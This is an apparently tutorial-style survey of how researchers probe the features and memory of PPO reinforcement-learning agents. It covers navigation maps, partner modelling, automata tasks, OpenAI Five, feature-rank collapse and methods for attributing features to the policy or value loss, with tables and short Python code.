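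The most detailed probes of a PPO agent's memory are in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023). The agent has to reach a given point in a simulated house without vision. It receives only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, and finds walls by bumping into them. It trained for about 2 billion steps with a distributed version of PPO, and reached the goal 95 per cent of the time in new houses.

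The agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position hardly changes. A linear probe on the 3,072 numbers in the state of the agent's three-layer LSTM predicted with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. A probe on only ten of those numbers reached 96 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues compare the result with random guessing, which scores 50 per cent, but always guessing the more common outcome would score higher if most steps passed without a collision.

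Detecting a collision requires remembering only the previous step. Wijmans and colleagues tested how much further back the agent's memory matters by rebuilding that memory at each step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, the agent almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000. Agents trained with a limit of 256 steps also did worse than the unrestricted agent, so the longer history itself seems to help, and the drop in performance doesn't seem to be just the result of giving an agent a shortened memory it had never trained with.

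To test whether the agent's memory contained a map, they trained a nonlinear decoder to predict the floor plan within 2.5 metres of the agent's path from its final memory. They scored each prediction by intersection over union, the area shared by the true and predicted maps divided by the total area the two cover. Training made the map much easier to decode, with an average score of 32.5 per cent for the trained agent and 12.5 per cent for an untrained network moved along the same paths.

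However, some of the map may come from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, because corridors in houses usually have two. The path alone also reveals much of the free space, since the agent can't have walked through walls. Giving a decoder the recorded path instead of the memory would show how much the LSTM adds to a list of past positions.

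In a second experiment, Wijmans and colleagues tested whether another agent could use the first agent's memory. They copied its final memory into a new agent of the same design and trained the new agent to make the same journey again. They measured path efficiency on a scale where 100 per cent means always reaching the goal by the shortest route. The first agent scored 62.9 per cent and the second 85.0 per cent. New agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower than the second agent, so the copied memory accounts for that much of the gain.

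The memory was also selective. A decoder for past positions made larger errors on detours that led nowhere than on the rest of the route, which agrees with Lambrechts and Bolland's finding about irrelevant variables. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps when they tried to decode floor plans from agents with a depth camera. An agent that can see the walls may have little need to remember them, so the result for blind agents may not apply to agents that play from images.

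### A partner's speed and destination

Another agent's abilities are hidden state that can be inferred only from its behaviour. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used PPO to train GRU agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions on each of two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving. The trained agent could decide which task its partner worked on, but it had to infer how fast the partner was at each.

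Linear probes predicted those speeds from the agent's hidden states. At the start of an episode they did no better than a baseline trained on random data, because the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Accuracy rose as the episode went on. It was highest for agents that had trained with many partners and could assign tasks, and much lower for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not influence them.

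This pattern suggests that PPO agents learn a partner's abilities when the information is useful, but two other explanations are possible. An agent that assigns tasks well gives a fast server more serving to do, so a probe might decode the partner's speed from the agent's own assignments. Mon-Williams and colleagues also averaged the hidden states from the start of the episode up to the time of the test. If one feature registered only whether the partner had just acted, its average over 100 steps would reveal the partner's speed even if no single hidden state did. Probing individual hidden states would show whether the network had accumulated the information.

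An informal blog post from 2026, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a smaller experiment. Two agents on a 9 × 7 grid must each reach one of three corridors, and neither knows the other's destination. A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the other's corridor with an F1 of 0.344 at the start, about chance, and 0.903 by step five. By then the partner may have been visibly heading for its corridor, so a probe on the partner's position would be a useful baseline. The agents also shared weights, which the post calls a major confound.

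The post then tests whether the agent uses this information, by adding the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's memory during play. The action probabilities changed slightly at that step, but the agent's longer-term behaviour did not. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random direction, 1.35 times as large. This was one small experiment, so it cannot show how often a probe's direction has so little effect.

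### Hidden automata with a known best score

In navigation and cooking games, it is hard to say exactly what an agent needs to remember or how well it could play. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) avoids both problems by using tasks small enough to solve exactly. The paper is a single-author preprint on small networks (about 63,000 weights in the main experiments), but its measurements separate several explanations that are usually hard to tell apart.

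Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that updates its state whenever it receives a symbol. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees the symbols, the time remaining and whether it controls the current step, but not the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the episode ends in an accepting state, which for parity means an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

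Suppose the symbols so far are 1, 0, 1, 1, and one step remains. The count of 1s is odd, so an agent that controls the last step should choose 1. To make that choice reliably, it has to track parity correctly through the whole episode, because missing a single 1 reverses the answer.

Since the automaton is known, Allchin can compute the best possible result. With $r$ steps left in state $q$, the probability of success under perfect play is

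$$V(q,r) = p\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1) + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent controls a step, $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$, and the average $\mathbb{E}_a$ is over random symbols. In parity, a perfect agent always succeeds if it controls the last step and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, which gives 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time. Allchin divides every agent's success rate by the best achievable rate, so random play has a normalised reward of 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.67.

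The policy is a GRU with 128 units. A linear probe predicts the true state from the GRU's features, with each episode assigned entirely to the training set or the test set. Allchin also trained a GRU directly on the correct states to check that the network could represent them. This GRU predicted the states perfectly, even in episodes four times longer than those in training. So when the PPO agent's features lack the state, the cause is how the agent learned, not the network's capacity.

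The table compares PPO with A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm, on parity and on a task where the symbols form a binary number that has to be divisible by 3. "Full credit" means that every action receives the whole final reward, and "discounted" means that earlier actions receive less. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Each figure is an average over five seeds with a 95% interval.

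| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |

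On parity, A2C agents played no better than chance and their features contained almost no information about the state. PPO agents did better on both measures, but unevenly across seeds. The PPO set-up also processed advantages differently and reused each batch of data, so the clipped loss alone may not explain the improvement. With five times as much training, A2C reached a reward of 0.95 and a probe gap of 0.34 on divisibility by 3, but stayed at chance on parity.

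A gap of 0.34 is close to the maximum for a skilled agent. Agents that received the true state as an extra training signal reached only 0.36, because skilled agents spend more time in some states than in others, so guessing the most common state is right more often. For this reason, Allchin's larger comparison uses recovery instead of the probe gap.

### Why some states are harder to learn

In parity, a 1 switches the state between even and odd, and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so two different states never lead to the same state on the same symbol. Allchin calls an automaton with this property a permutation automaton. An agent in such a task can never forget the past and start again. If the state were just the last symbol, each new symbol would replace the old state, and a very short memory would be enough.

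Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton failed the state probe if average recovery across the five agents was below 0.5. It counted as solved if it passed and the normalised reward was at least 0.85.

| Automata | Number | Failed the state probe | Passed, but low reward | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
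| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Permutation automata failed in 86 of 103 cases (83 per cent), compared with 40 per cent for other automata. Varying the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the failure rate for permutation automata only moderately. Allchin deliberately included many hard permutation automata that random generation rarely produces, so the table does not show how common such failures are in general.

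A possible cause is that the final reward contains little information about early actions. In parity, one random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Suppose the agent's later choices ignore both an early action and the symbols that follow it. Allchin shows that the average learning signal for that action, with $s$ steps still to come, is then at most proportional to

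$$\big(p + (1-p)\,\sigma\big)^s,$$

where $\sigma$ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states. For parity $\sigma$ is 0, so with $p = 0.5$ and ten steps left the factor is about 0.001. An agent that responds to later symbols can escape this limit, so the argument explains why learning is slow to start without proving that it must fail.

The probe results also depend on which policy generates the data. When Allchin probed the same networks on random play instead of on-policy data, the number of permutation automata that failed rose from 86 to 93. On a counter with five states, average recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. Patterns in the agent's behavior had apparently raised the scores of some on-policy probes, which is the visitation problem described earlier. Replacing the linear probe with a small MLP hardly changed the results, so a simple nonlinear code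 for the state probably doesn't explain the failures.

### Lacking the state or controlling poorly

Two agents can earn equally poor rewards for different reasons. Allchin distinguishes a perception gap, in which the features don't encode a state that the network could have represented, from a planning gap, in which the probe can decode the state but the agent still controls the automaton badly.

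One task uses the checksum of a product barcode, an automaton with 20 states. The agent's normalised reward was only 0.18, and the probe scored only 0.03 above guessing the most common state, which is a perception gap. In another task, the sequence has to end with 1000. The reward was also low, at 0.41, but the probe beat the same baseline by 0.62, so the state was decodable. Even an untrained GRU may keep traces of the last few symbols, so probing one would help show how much of this decodability came from training.

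Giving the agent more information about the state is a natural remedy for a perception gap, but it may do little for an agent that already has the state and chooses badly. For a counter with five states, Allchin gave the agent an extra symbol at each step that revealed the state 10 per cent of the time. In comparable runs without the symbol, the average reward was 0.50 and the probe gap was 0.14. With the symbol, they rose to 0.90 and 0.38, and training the agent to predict it raised them to 0.93 and 0.47.

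A planning gap could mean that the policy ignores the decoded state or uses it imperfectly. Allchin tested this on a task where the sequence has to end with 101, by changing the features along the probe's direction from one state to another. If the policy uses that direction, its preferred action should change to the one that suits the new state. This happened in 4 to 47 per cent of cases across five agents, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random changes of the same size. Only three of the five agents were more sensitive than chance. Poor control therefore doesn't prove that the policy ignores a decodable state.

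The effect was clearer in seven agents that Allchin had also trained to predict the true state. The preferred action changed as expected in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random changes. But these agents trained directly on the labels, so their results show what a successful test looks like rather than what PPO learns from reward alone.

Of the 106 automata that failed the probe, only two had a normalised reward of at least 0.85, so agents that play well in these tasks usually encode the state. Agents that play badly may or may not encode it. This may not hold for Atari games, which may offer many more shortcuts than these tasks.

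### Predicting the next achievement

A probe can also be trained to predict future events. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) did this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and many of them require others first. The agent earns a reward the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. It sees its immediate surroundings and its inventory.

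Moon and colleagues froze the PPO agent's feed-forward encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features to predict the next achievement. The classifier was right 44.9 per cent of the time, but its median confidence in the correct answer was only 0.240. They then added contrastive training, which pulls the features of each situation towards those of the next achievement and pushes them away from those of other situations. Accuracy rose to 73.6 per cent and median confidence to 0.752.

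Moon and colleagues call the 44.9 per cent surprising, but they report no score for a random encoder or for always guessing the most common achievement. Guessing uniformly among the 22 achievements would be right 4.5 per cent of the time, but some achievements are much more common than others, and the inventory gives strong clues about which comes next. A player with a wooden pickaxe and no stone, for example, will probably collect stone soon. An untrained encoder might preserve enough information about the inventory for a probe to make the same inference.

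The test set may also have been too easy. Moon and colleagues sampled 50,000 training states and 10,000 test states from the same batch of 215,578. If they sampled at random without separating episodes, about 93 per cent of test states had a training state within five steps. The next achievement stays the same until the player unlocks it, so those neighbouring states usually had the same label.

The labels also come from the next steps of a separate expert agent, which Moon and colleagues had trained with their contrastive method, rather than from the PPO agent's own. The probe therefore tests whether PPO features predict what the expert will do, and a PPO agent that was about to do something else would be marked wrong. The choice of expert may also favour the contrastive encoder, which had learned from similar play. The large improvement still shows that a feed-forward encoder can make the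 next achievement much easier to decode than it is after PPO alone. This is less surprising given that the added training rewards almost exactly what the probe measures.

### Forecasts and plans in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, had an LSTM for each of its five characters and learned through PPO by playing against itself. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained MLP probes on its hidden states to predict future events, such as the destruction of a tower. The label at each step was

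$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and $\gamma$ is 1 − 1/900. With about 7.5 steps per second, the label is roughly 0.78 when the tower will fall in 30 seconds and 0.47 when it will fall in 90. Training used slices of only 34 seconds, so at the end of each slice the probe's own prediction stood in for what came later. The method needs a chosen list of events, unlike the label-free value probes for Pong that a later section describes.

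Raiman and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 games. Predictions of the team's own objectives improved until about version 10,000 of the agent, and predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000. In one game against the champions, the probe predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. The researchers interpret such results as evidence that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

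The same results could come from forecasting. A spectator who sees five characters gathering near a weak tower can predict that it will fall without knowing anyone's plan. The probes also predict the enemy's objectives, which supports this reading because those are not the agent's own plans. However, in self-play the enemy uses a similar network. Raiman and colleagues compared versions of the agent but did not train a probe on the game observations alone, so their results do not show how much the hidden state adds to what the current situation already reveals.

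A plan should also affect what the agent does. If a feature encodes a plan to attack the middle towers, changing it should send the team somewhere else, but changing a feature that only predicts the attack might not. Researchers have run this kind of test on agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban (described in a later section), but Raiman and colleagues did not run it on OpenAI Five.

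## How the policy and value losses shape a shared extractor

A value estimate predicts future reward, so the value loss favours features that predict coming events, whether or not the agent plans them. When the policy and value heads share an extractor, a researcher can find such a feature with a probe and mistake it for part of the policy. In the maze game, the value depends on how many steps remain until the agent opens the door, while the policy only has to choose the next move. A probe that decodes the number of steps from a shared $z$ may therefore be decoding information that only the value head needs.

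A recent overview, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that if the value loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting reward but poor for improving the policy. The value loss can easily dominate when rewards are large. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the value errors about ten times as large, but the policy term stays about the same size because most PPO implementations rescale the advantages.

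### The features each loss needs

Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation by two conditions. The features must allow the loss to get as low as any features would, and the extractor must produce the fewest distinct feature vectors of all extractors that achieve this. An optimal extractor therefore keeps only the information needed to minimize its own loss.

On the assembly line described earlier, the best policy needs only two feature vectors, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The agent earns more for a correct decision than for a wrong one, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The best policy always decides correctly, so its value depends only on how many parts are left, and the value head needs features that distinguish those counts. The table uses a reward of 1 per correct decision and no discounting.

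| Part under inspection | Parts left | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | accept | 5 |
| Defective | 5 | reject | 5 |
| Good | 2 | accept | 2 |
| Defective | 2 | reject | 2 |

The ideal policy features merge the two "accept" rows and the two "reject" rows, while the ideal value features merge rows with equal values and so lose the difference between good and defective parts. An agent with only the value features would do best to reject every part, because rejecting keeps the episode going. A shared extractor has to distinguish all four rows to serve both heads. A probe could then decode the number of parts left from its features, even though the best policy doesn't depend on that number.

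The value loss also favours features that identify the level. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) points out that a value network trained with squared error learns the average value across environments it cannot tell apart. Suppose two mazes produce the same features, but the true value is 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best single estimate is 0.6, which is off by 0.3 in both. Any feature that distinguishes the mazes, such as the brightness of one wall, would remove this error. The policy does not need that feature if the best move is the same in both mazes.

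### Four measures of information

Garcin and colleagues test whether real extractors specialise in this way using mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent and larger the more knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The four measures use the features $Z$, the features $Z'$ one step later, the training level $L$, the action $A$ between the two steps, and the discounted reward $V$ that the agent went on to collect. The last two columns show the measures for the ideal features on the assembly line, assuming that defects occur at random and are unrelated to the length of the line.

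| Measure | What the features reveal | Ideal policy features | Ideal value features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | the training level | little | more |
| $I(Z;V)$ | the reward still to come | almost nothing | as much as possible |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | the action between two steps | as much as possible | almost nothing |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | the features one step later | almost nothing | a lot |

The policy features contain almost no information about the next step, because whether one part is defective doesn't predict whether the next one is. The value features do contain information about the next step, because the number of parts left falls by one with each step. Even the ideal policy features can contain a little information about the level, since some levels have more defective parts than others.

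### Separate extractors in Procgen

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on the 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game and 25 million steps. They estimated the four measures from 4,096 sampled steps of each agent's play. The table shows how each measure changes from a shared extractor to each of two separate ones.

| Measure | Policy's own extractor | Value's own extractor |
|---|---|---|
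| Level identity, $I(Z;L)$ | −20% | +35% |
| Value, $I(Z;V)$ | +37% | +41% |
| Action from consecutive features, $I((Z,Z');A)$ | +23% | −48% |
| Link between consecutive features, $I(Z;Z')$ | −96% | +324% |

Seven of the eight changes are in the direction the assembly line suggests. The exception is that value information in the policy's extractor increased by 37 per cent, even though that extractor no longer receives any gradient from the value loss.

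Garcin and colleagues divided the information in the features by the information in the observations to calculate the share that the extractor keeps.

| Extractor | Share of value information kept | Share of level information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 89.3% ± 2 | 65.2% ± 3 |
| Separate, policy | 90.1% ± 4 | 52.3% ± 3 |
| Separate, value | 93.7% ± 3 | 88.4% ± 2 |

The policy's extractor keeps about the same share of value information as the shared one, so most of the 37 per cent must come from the frames. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the value network, through the advantages, steers the policy towards situations that are informative about value. The share of level information, however, drops from 65.2 to 52.3 per cent. This relative fall of 20 per cent matches the change in the first table, so the extractor itself has changed.

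The shared and separate agents also trained for different numbers of epochs, or passes over each batch of data. The shared agents used three epochs for both losses, whereas the separate agents used one for the policy and nine for the value. Extra epochs give a network more chance to memorise its training levels, so they may explain part of the difference in level information. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because Garcin and colleagues report the same specialisation in Brax, a set of simulated-robot tasks, where both networks used one epoch. But they list no shared PPO agent for Brax, so the Procgen percentages still lack a comparison with equal training.

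### Level information and generalisation

Level information matters because an agent can succeed by recognising its training levels instead of learning the game. Garcin and colleagues give an upper bound on the difference between the average return on the training levels and on all levels:

$$\text{return}_{\text{train}} - \text{return}_{\text{all}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $Z_A$ is the policy's features, and $D$ is a constant such that all values lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. In the maze game, values lie between 0 and 1, so $D = 2$. With 200 equally common levels, features that identify every level perfectly contain $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats of information, and the bound is 0.46. Removing 20 per cent of that information lowers the bound to 0.41.

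The bound limits how large the gap can be. It doesn't imply that an agent with a lot of level information generalises badly, because the policy head may ignore that information. It also doesn't imply that removing level information improves the return on new levels. With separate extractors, phasic policy gradient, the PPO variant mentioned earlier, performed better than PPO even though its policy features kept more of the level information (75.5 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for PPO).

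That algorithm periodically trains the policy's extractor to predict value, using much larger and more varied batches than PPO does. To explain why this can help, Garcin and colleagues split value information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = \underbrace{I(Z;V \mid L)}_{\text{holds within levels}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)}_{\text{specific to a level}}.$$

In the maze game, "the value rises near the door" applies across levels, while "this maze has a short route" is specific to one level. The experiments suggest that varied batches add mainly the first kind of information. A researcher who can decode the value from a policy's features would therefore also have to test the probe on new levels before concluding that the policy has overfitted.

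### Mutual information compared with probe accuracy

Garcin and colleagues estimate mutual information from distances between feature vectors. For level identity, they find the distance from each frame to its third-nearest neighbour from the same level, then count all the frames, from any level, within that distance. If the count is close to three, the features group frames by level and the estimate is high.

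This method picks up nonlinear relations and requires no choice of probe size. It also makes $I(Z;Z')$ practical to measure, whereas a probe would have to predict hundreds of numbers at once. But it doesn't show whether a linear policy head could extract the information. Multiplying one feature by 1,000 can also change the estimate, because that feature then dominates the distances, even though the true mutual information and the accuracy of a probe on standardised features stay the same.

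High-dimensional inputs can also make the estimates assign more information to the features than to the observations they come from, which is impossible. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to underestimates for the observations and cap the shares at 100 per cent. The shares in the table above depend on the same estimates, so small differences between them mean little.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument about perfect probes also applies here. If both extractors give every frame its own feature vector, a difference in the estimates reflects only how closely each extractor groups frames from the same level. That difference is still worth knowing, but like a linear probe's accuracy, it describes how the features are arranged.

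A probe is the better tool for a named property such as the key's position, because it is scored on held-out frames and can have the same form as the policy head. A researcher can also fit probes for the level, the return and the action. The level probe needs its training and held-out frames split by episode instead of by level.

### How PPO features lose rank

A probe also depends on how many different directions the features use. If all 512 features rise and fall together, they contain only one number's worth of variation. Feature rank measures this. The researcher arranges the features of $N$ frames in a matrix with one row per frame and computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_D$, which give the size of the data along its main directions. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, mainly report the smallest number of directions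 that account for 99 per cent of the sum of squares:

$$\text{rank} = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99\Big\}.$$

For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.5, the first direction accounts for 98.8 per cent and the first two for 99.8 per cent, so the rank is 2. Another common measure, srank, does not square the singular values and gives 3 for the same data. Moalla and colleagues compared five such measures and found that they usually rise and fall together but have different values, so a report has to name the one it uses.

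The experiments covered six Atari games and four simulated robots, with two activation functions for each robot and five seeds per setting. Most of the PPO agents had separate policy and value networks. The policy's rank fell during training in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot set-ups. In three games and three of the four robot tasks, the agent's performance eventually collapsed too. Training for more epochs per batch made the decline start earlier, but in Phoenix the standard four epochs also led to collapse when training continued for 200 million steps.

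In a collapsed policy, nearly all the features were zero in every frame. The action scores were therefore just the head's biases, and the agent chose its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every frame. No probe could decode anything from such features. The value network often still had a high rank, so a probe on its extractor might have worked well.

PPO's clipping should prevent such drastic changes, but it applies to each frame separately. Moalla and colleagues analyse the extreme case where only one feature remains. Suppose this feature is 1 in frame $x$ and 3 in frame $y$, the agent has two actions with equal starting probabilities, and "left" turned out well in both frames. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, clipping removes the gradient from $y$ once the probability of "left" there reaches 0.55. The probability in $x$ has risen less, so the gradient from $x$ keeps changing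 the same weights. By the time "left" reaches 0.55 in $x$, it has reached about 0.65 in $y$, well past the limit.

Collapsed networks were also worse at learning new targets. Moalla and colleagues trained saved checkpoints to imitate a random network for a fixed number of steps. The imitation error was larger for later checkpoints and rose sharply around the collapse. They also prevented the collapse in two games by penalising large changes in the inputs to the last layer's ReLUs, which kept the rank higher. This supports a causal link between the features and the collapse.

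In Phoenix and Name This Game, which give frequent rewards, sharing the extractor prevented the most extreme losses of rank but also made very high ranks less common. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the shared features collapsed and the agent failed. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when Moalla and colleagues hid 90 per cent of the rewards.

This may explain the very weak probe scores in Montezuma's Revenge, where Anand and colleagues' agent never scored. Without rewards, the value targets approach zero in every frame, the advantages contain only the value network's errors, and the entropy bonus favours equal probabilities for all actions. An extractor that outputs the same features for every frame is compatible with all three terms. They did not measure rank, so this remains a hypothesis.

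Moalla and colleagues studied fairly small networks without memory or normalisation layers, and they caution that larger or differently built agents may behave differently.

### What later work adds

The way an agent collects data also affects its feature rank. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on ten Atari games in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*. In the games they examined, running more copies of a game in parallel raised the feature rank and reduced the share of inactive units. Two agents can therefore differ in rank simply because one trained on 8 copies and the other on 128.

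A high rank doesn't guarantee good features. *PRIME* (2026) compares a multi-agent version of PPO with a method that repairs dormant (nearly inactive) units, in a simulation of drones that restore emergency communications. The PPO agents had a rank of about 9 to 10, compared with 7 for the repair method, but 40 to 45 per cent of their units were dormant, compared with 10 to 18 per cent. *PRIME* suggests that noise from the dormant units inflated the rank, although it doesn't isolate that effect. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), by contrast, the PPO agents that performed best on a changing series of small games generally kept a higher rank.

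The share of dormant units, like a probe score, needs a baseline, because only an increase over an untrained network is evidence of damage. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that networks trained by evolutionary methods had no more dormant units than an untrained network of the same shape on the same states. With PPO, the share of dormant units kept rising from task to task in every setting with ReLUs.

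Papers on this subject also use "rank" for other matrices. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a limit on the rank of the PPO loss's Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss, as the agent's actions become less random. This result isn't about the features a probe reads.

### Probing several checkpoints

A probe on the final agent can miss a feature that was decodable halfway through training, so it is better to probe several checkpoints, including the untrained network. The researcher should collect frames from the play of several checkpoints, run the same frames through every checkpoint, and report feature rank, inactive units and average return alongside the probe's accuracy. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its rank measures separately for the encoder and the layers after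 it, which helps to locate a collapse in rank.

```python
def feature_stats(Z):                    # Z: frames x features
    dead = np.mean(np.all(Z == 0, axis=0))      # for ReLU features
    s = np.linalg.svd(Z - Z.mean(axis=0), compute_uv=False)
    if not s.any():
        return 0, dead                   # identical in every frame
    share = np.cumsum(s**2) / np.sum(s**2)
    return int(np.argmax(share > 0.99)) + 1, dead
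```

The code subtracts each feature's mean, but the formula above does not. This matters when the features lie far from zero. If the distance of their average from zero is 27.5 times their spread, as with the random encoders in Pong described earlier, the average accounts for more than 99.8 per cent of the sum of squares. Without subtracting the mean, the rank would then be 1 however much the features varied.

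If probe accuracy and rank fall together, the extractor may be collapsing. If accuracy falls while rank stays steady, the extractor has more likely replaced the property with others. Rank can also fall while accuracy holds, because a probe can easily decode a property that accounts for 0.5 per cent of the variance, even though that may be too little to count towards the rank.

### Attributing a feature with matched agents

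To find out which loss caused a shared extractor to learn a feature, a researcher can train matched agents and run the same probe on each.

1. Train at least five agents with a shared extractor and five with separate ones. Keep the number of steps, epochs and parallel games the same.
2. Train five more agents with a shared extractor that the value loss cannot change. In PyTorch, this means passing `z.detach()` to the value head.
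3. Pool frames from all the agents' play and run the same frames through every extractor, including several untrained ones.
4. Fit the same kind of probe to each set of features, tune its penalty separately, and average the scores for each agent before comparing groups.

The agents in step 2 isolate the effect of the value gradient better than agents with separate extractors do, because they have the same number of weights as the ordinary shared agents and can start from identical ones. Separate extractors double the largest part of the network. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the step 2 design in a PPO agent for industrial navigation, to keep the value loss from distorting features the policy needs. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) found that blocking the value gradient worked about as well as using separate networks, while letting both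 losses train the shared network led to collapse. Its agents used off-policy algorithms, so PPO may respond differently.

The invented recovery scores below are for two yes-or-no properties of the maze game.

| Extractor | More than 20 steps from the door | Wall to the agent's right |
|---|---|---|
| Random encoder | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Shared | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Shared, value gradient blocked | 0.40 | 0.72 |
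| Separate, policy | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Separate, value | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Blocking the value gradient removes most of the gain in probe score that training produced for distance to the door, so that feature probably comes from the value loss. The wall feature survives, which suggests that it comes from the policy loss. If scores vary between agents with a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between the means of two groups of five agents has a standard error of about 0.05. The drop from 0.75 to 0.40 is then clear, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.74 could easily be chance.

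The groups may also differ in skill, because a value head that cannot train the extractor may produce less accurate advantage estimates. If the agents with the blocked gradient play much worse, a missing feature may reflect less successful learning in general. Comparing checkpoints with similar average returns reduces this problem.

The comparison identifies which loss produced a feature, but not which heads use it. Once the value loss has made the distance to the door decodable from a shared $z$, the policy head can use that distance too, even if a policy trained alone would never have developed the feature. Determining whether the policy head does use it requires inspecting the heads' weights or changing the feature inside the agent.

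## Testing whether the policy uses what the probe finds

A probe can easily decode information that has no effect on the network's output. Ravichander and colleagues found that language models encoded properties that were useless for their task. They also built artificial tasks in which the property was pure noise, and probes still predicted it well above chance. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's features and measured how much its word predictions changed. The size of the change was not correlated with how well a probe had predicted the property.

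These results come from language models, but the same can happen in a PPO agent, for instance when the policy head ignores features that the value loss added to a shared extractor. Tests of whether the policy depends on a decoded property range in computation from a single matrix multiplication to playing whole episodes with altered features.

### Reading the heads' weights

If both heads are linear, moving the features from $z$ to $z + a\,d$, where $d$ is a direction and $a$ the size of the step, changes the action scores and the value by

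$$\Delta\,\text{scores} = a\,W_\pi d, \qquad \Delta V = a\,w_V^\top d .$$

Suppose an agent has three actions with equal probabilities and $W_\pi d = (1, 0, 0)$. A step of $a = 1$ raises the first score by 1, so the probability of the first action rises to $e/(e+1+1)$, or about 0.58, and the other two fall to about 0.21 each. If $W_\pi d = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ instead, all three scores rise by the same amount and the probabilities do not change. The value may still change, in which case the direction affects only the value head's output.

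Because equal changes to all the scores cancel, the researcher should subtract the average over actions from $W_\pi d$ before measuring its length. The researcher should also compare the result with that for a random direction, since almost any direction changes the scores a little. For example, if five actions have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, a random direction of length 1 in 512 dimensions changes the centred scores by about 0.09, whereas a direction of the same length along one of the weight vectors changes them by 0.89.

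```python
def head_effect(policy, d, n_random=1_000, seed=0):
    W = policy.action_net.weight.detach().cpu().numpy()
    u = policy.value_net.weight.detach().cpu().numpy()[0]
    W = W - W.mean(axis=0)               # equal changes cancel
    r = np.random.default_rng(seed).normal(size=(n_random, len(d)))
    r *= np.linalg.norm(d) / np.linalg.norm(r, axis=1, keepdims=True)
    return {"policy": np.linalg.norm(W @ d),
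            "policy, random": np.linalg.norm(r @ W.T, axis=1),
            "value": abs(u @ d),
            "value, random": abs(r @ u)}
```

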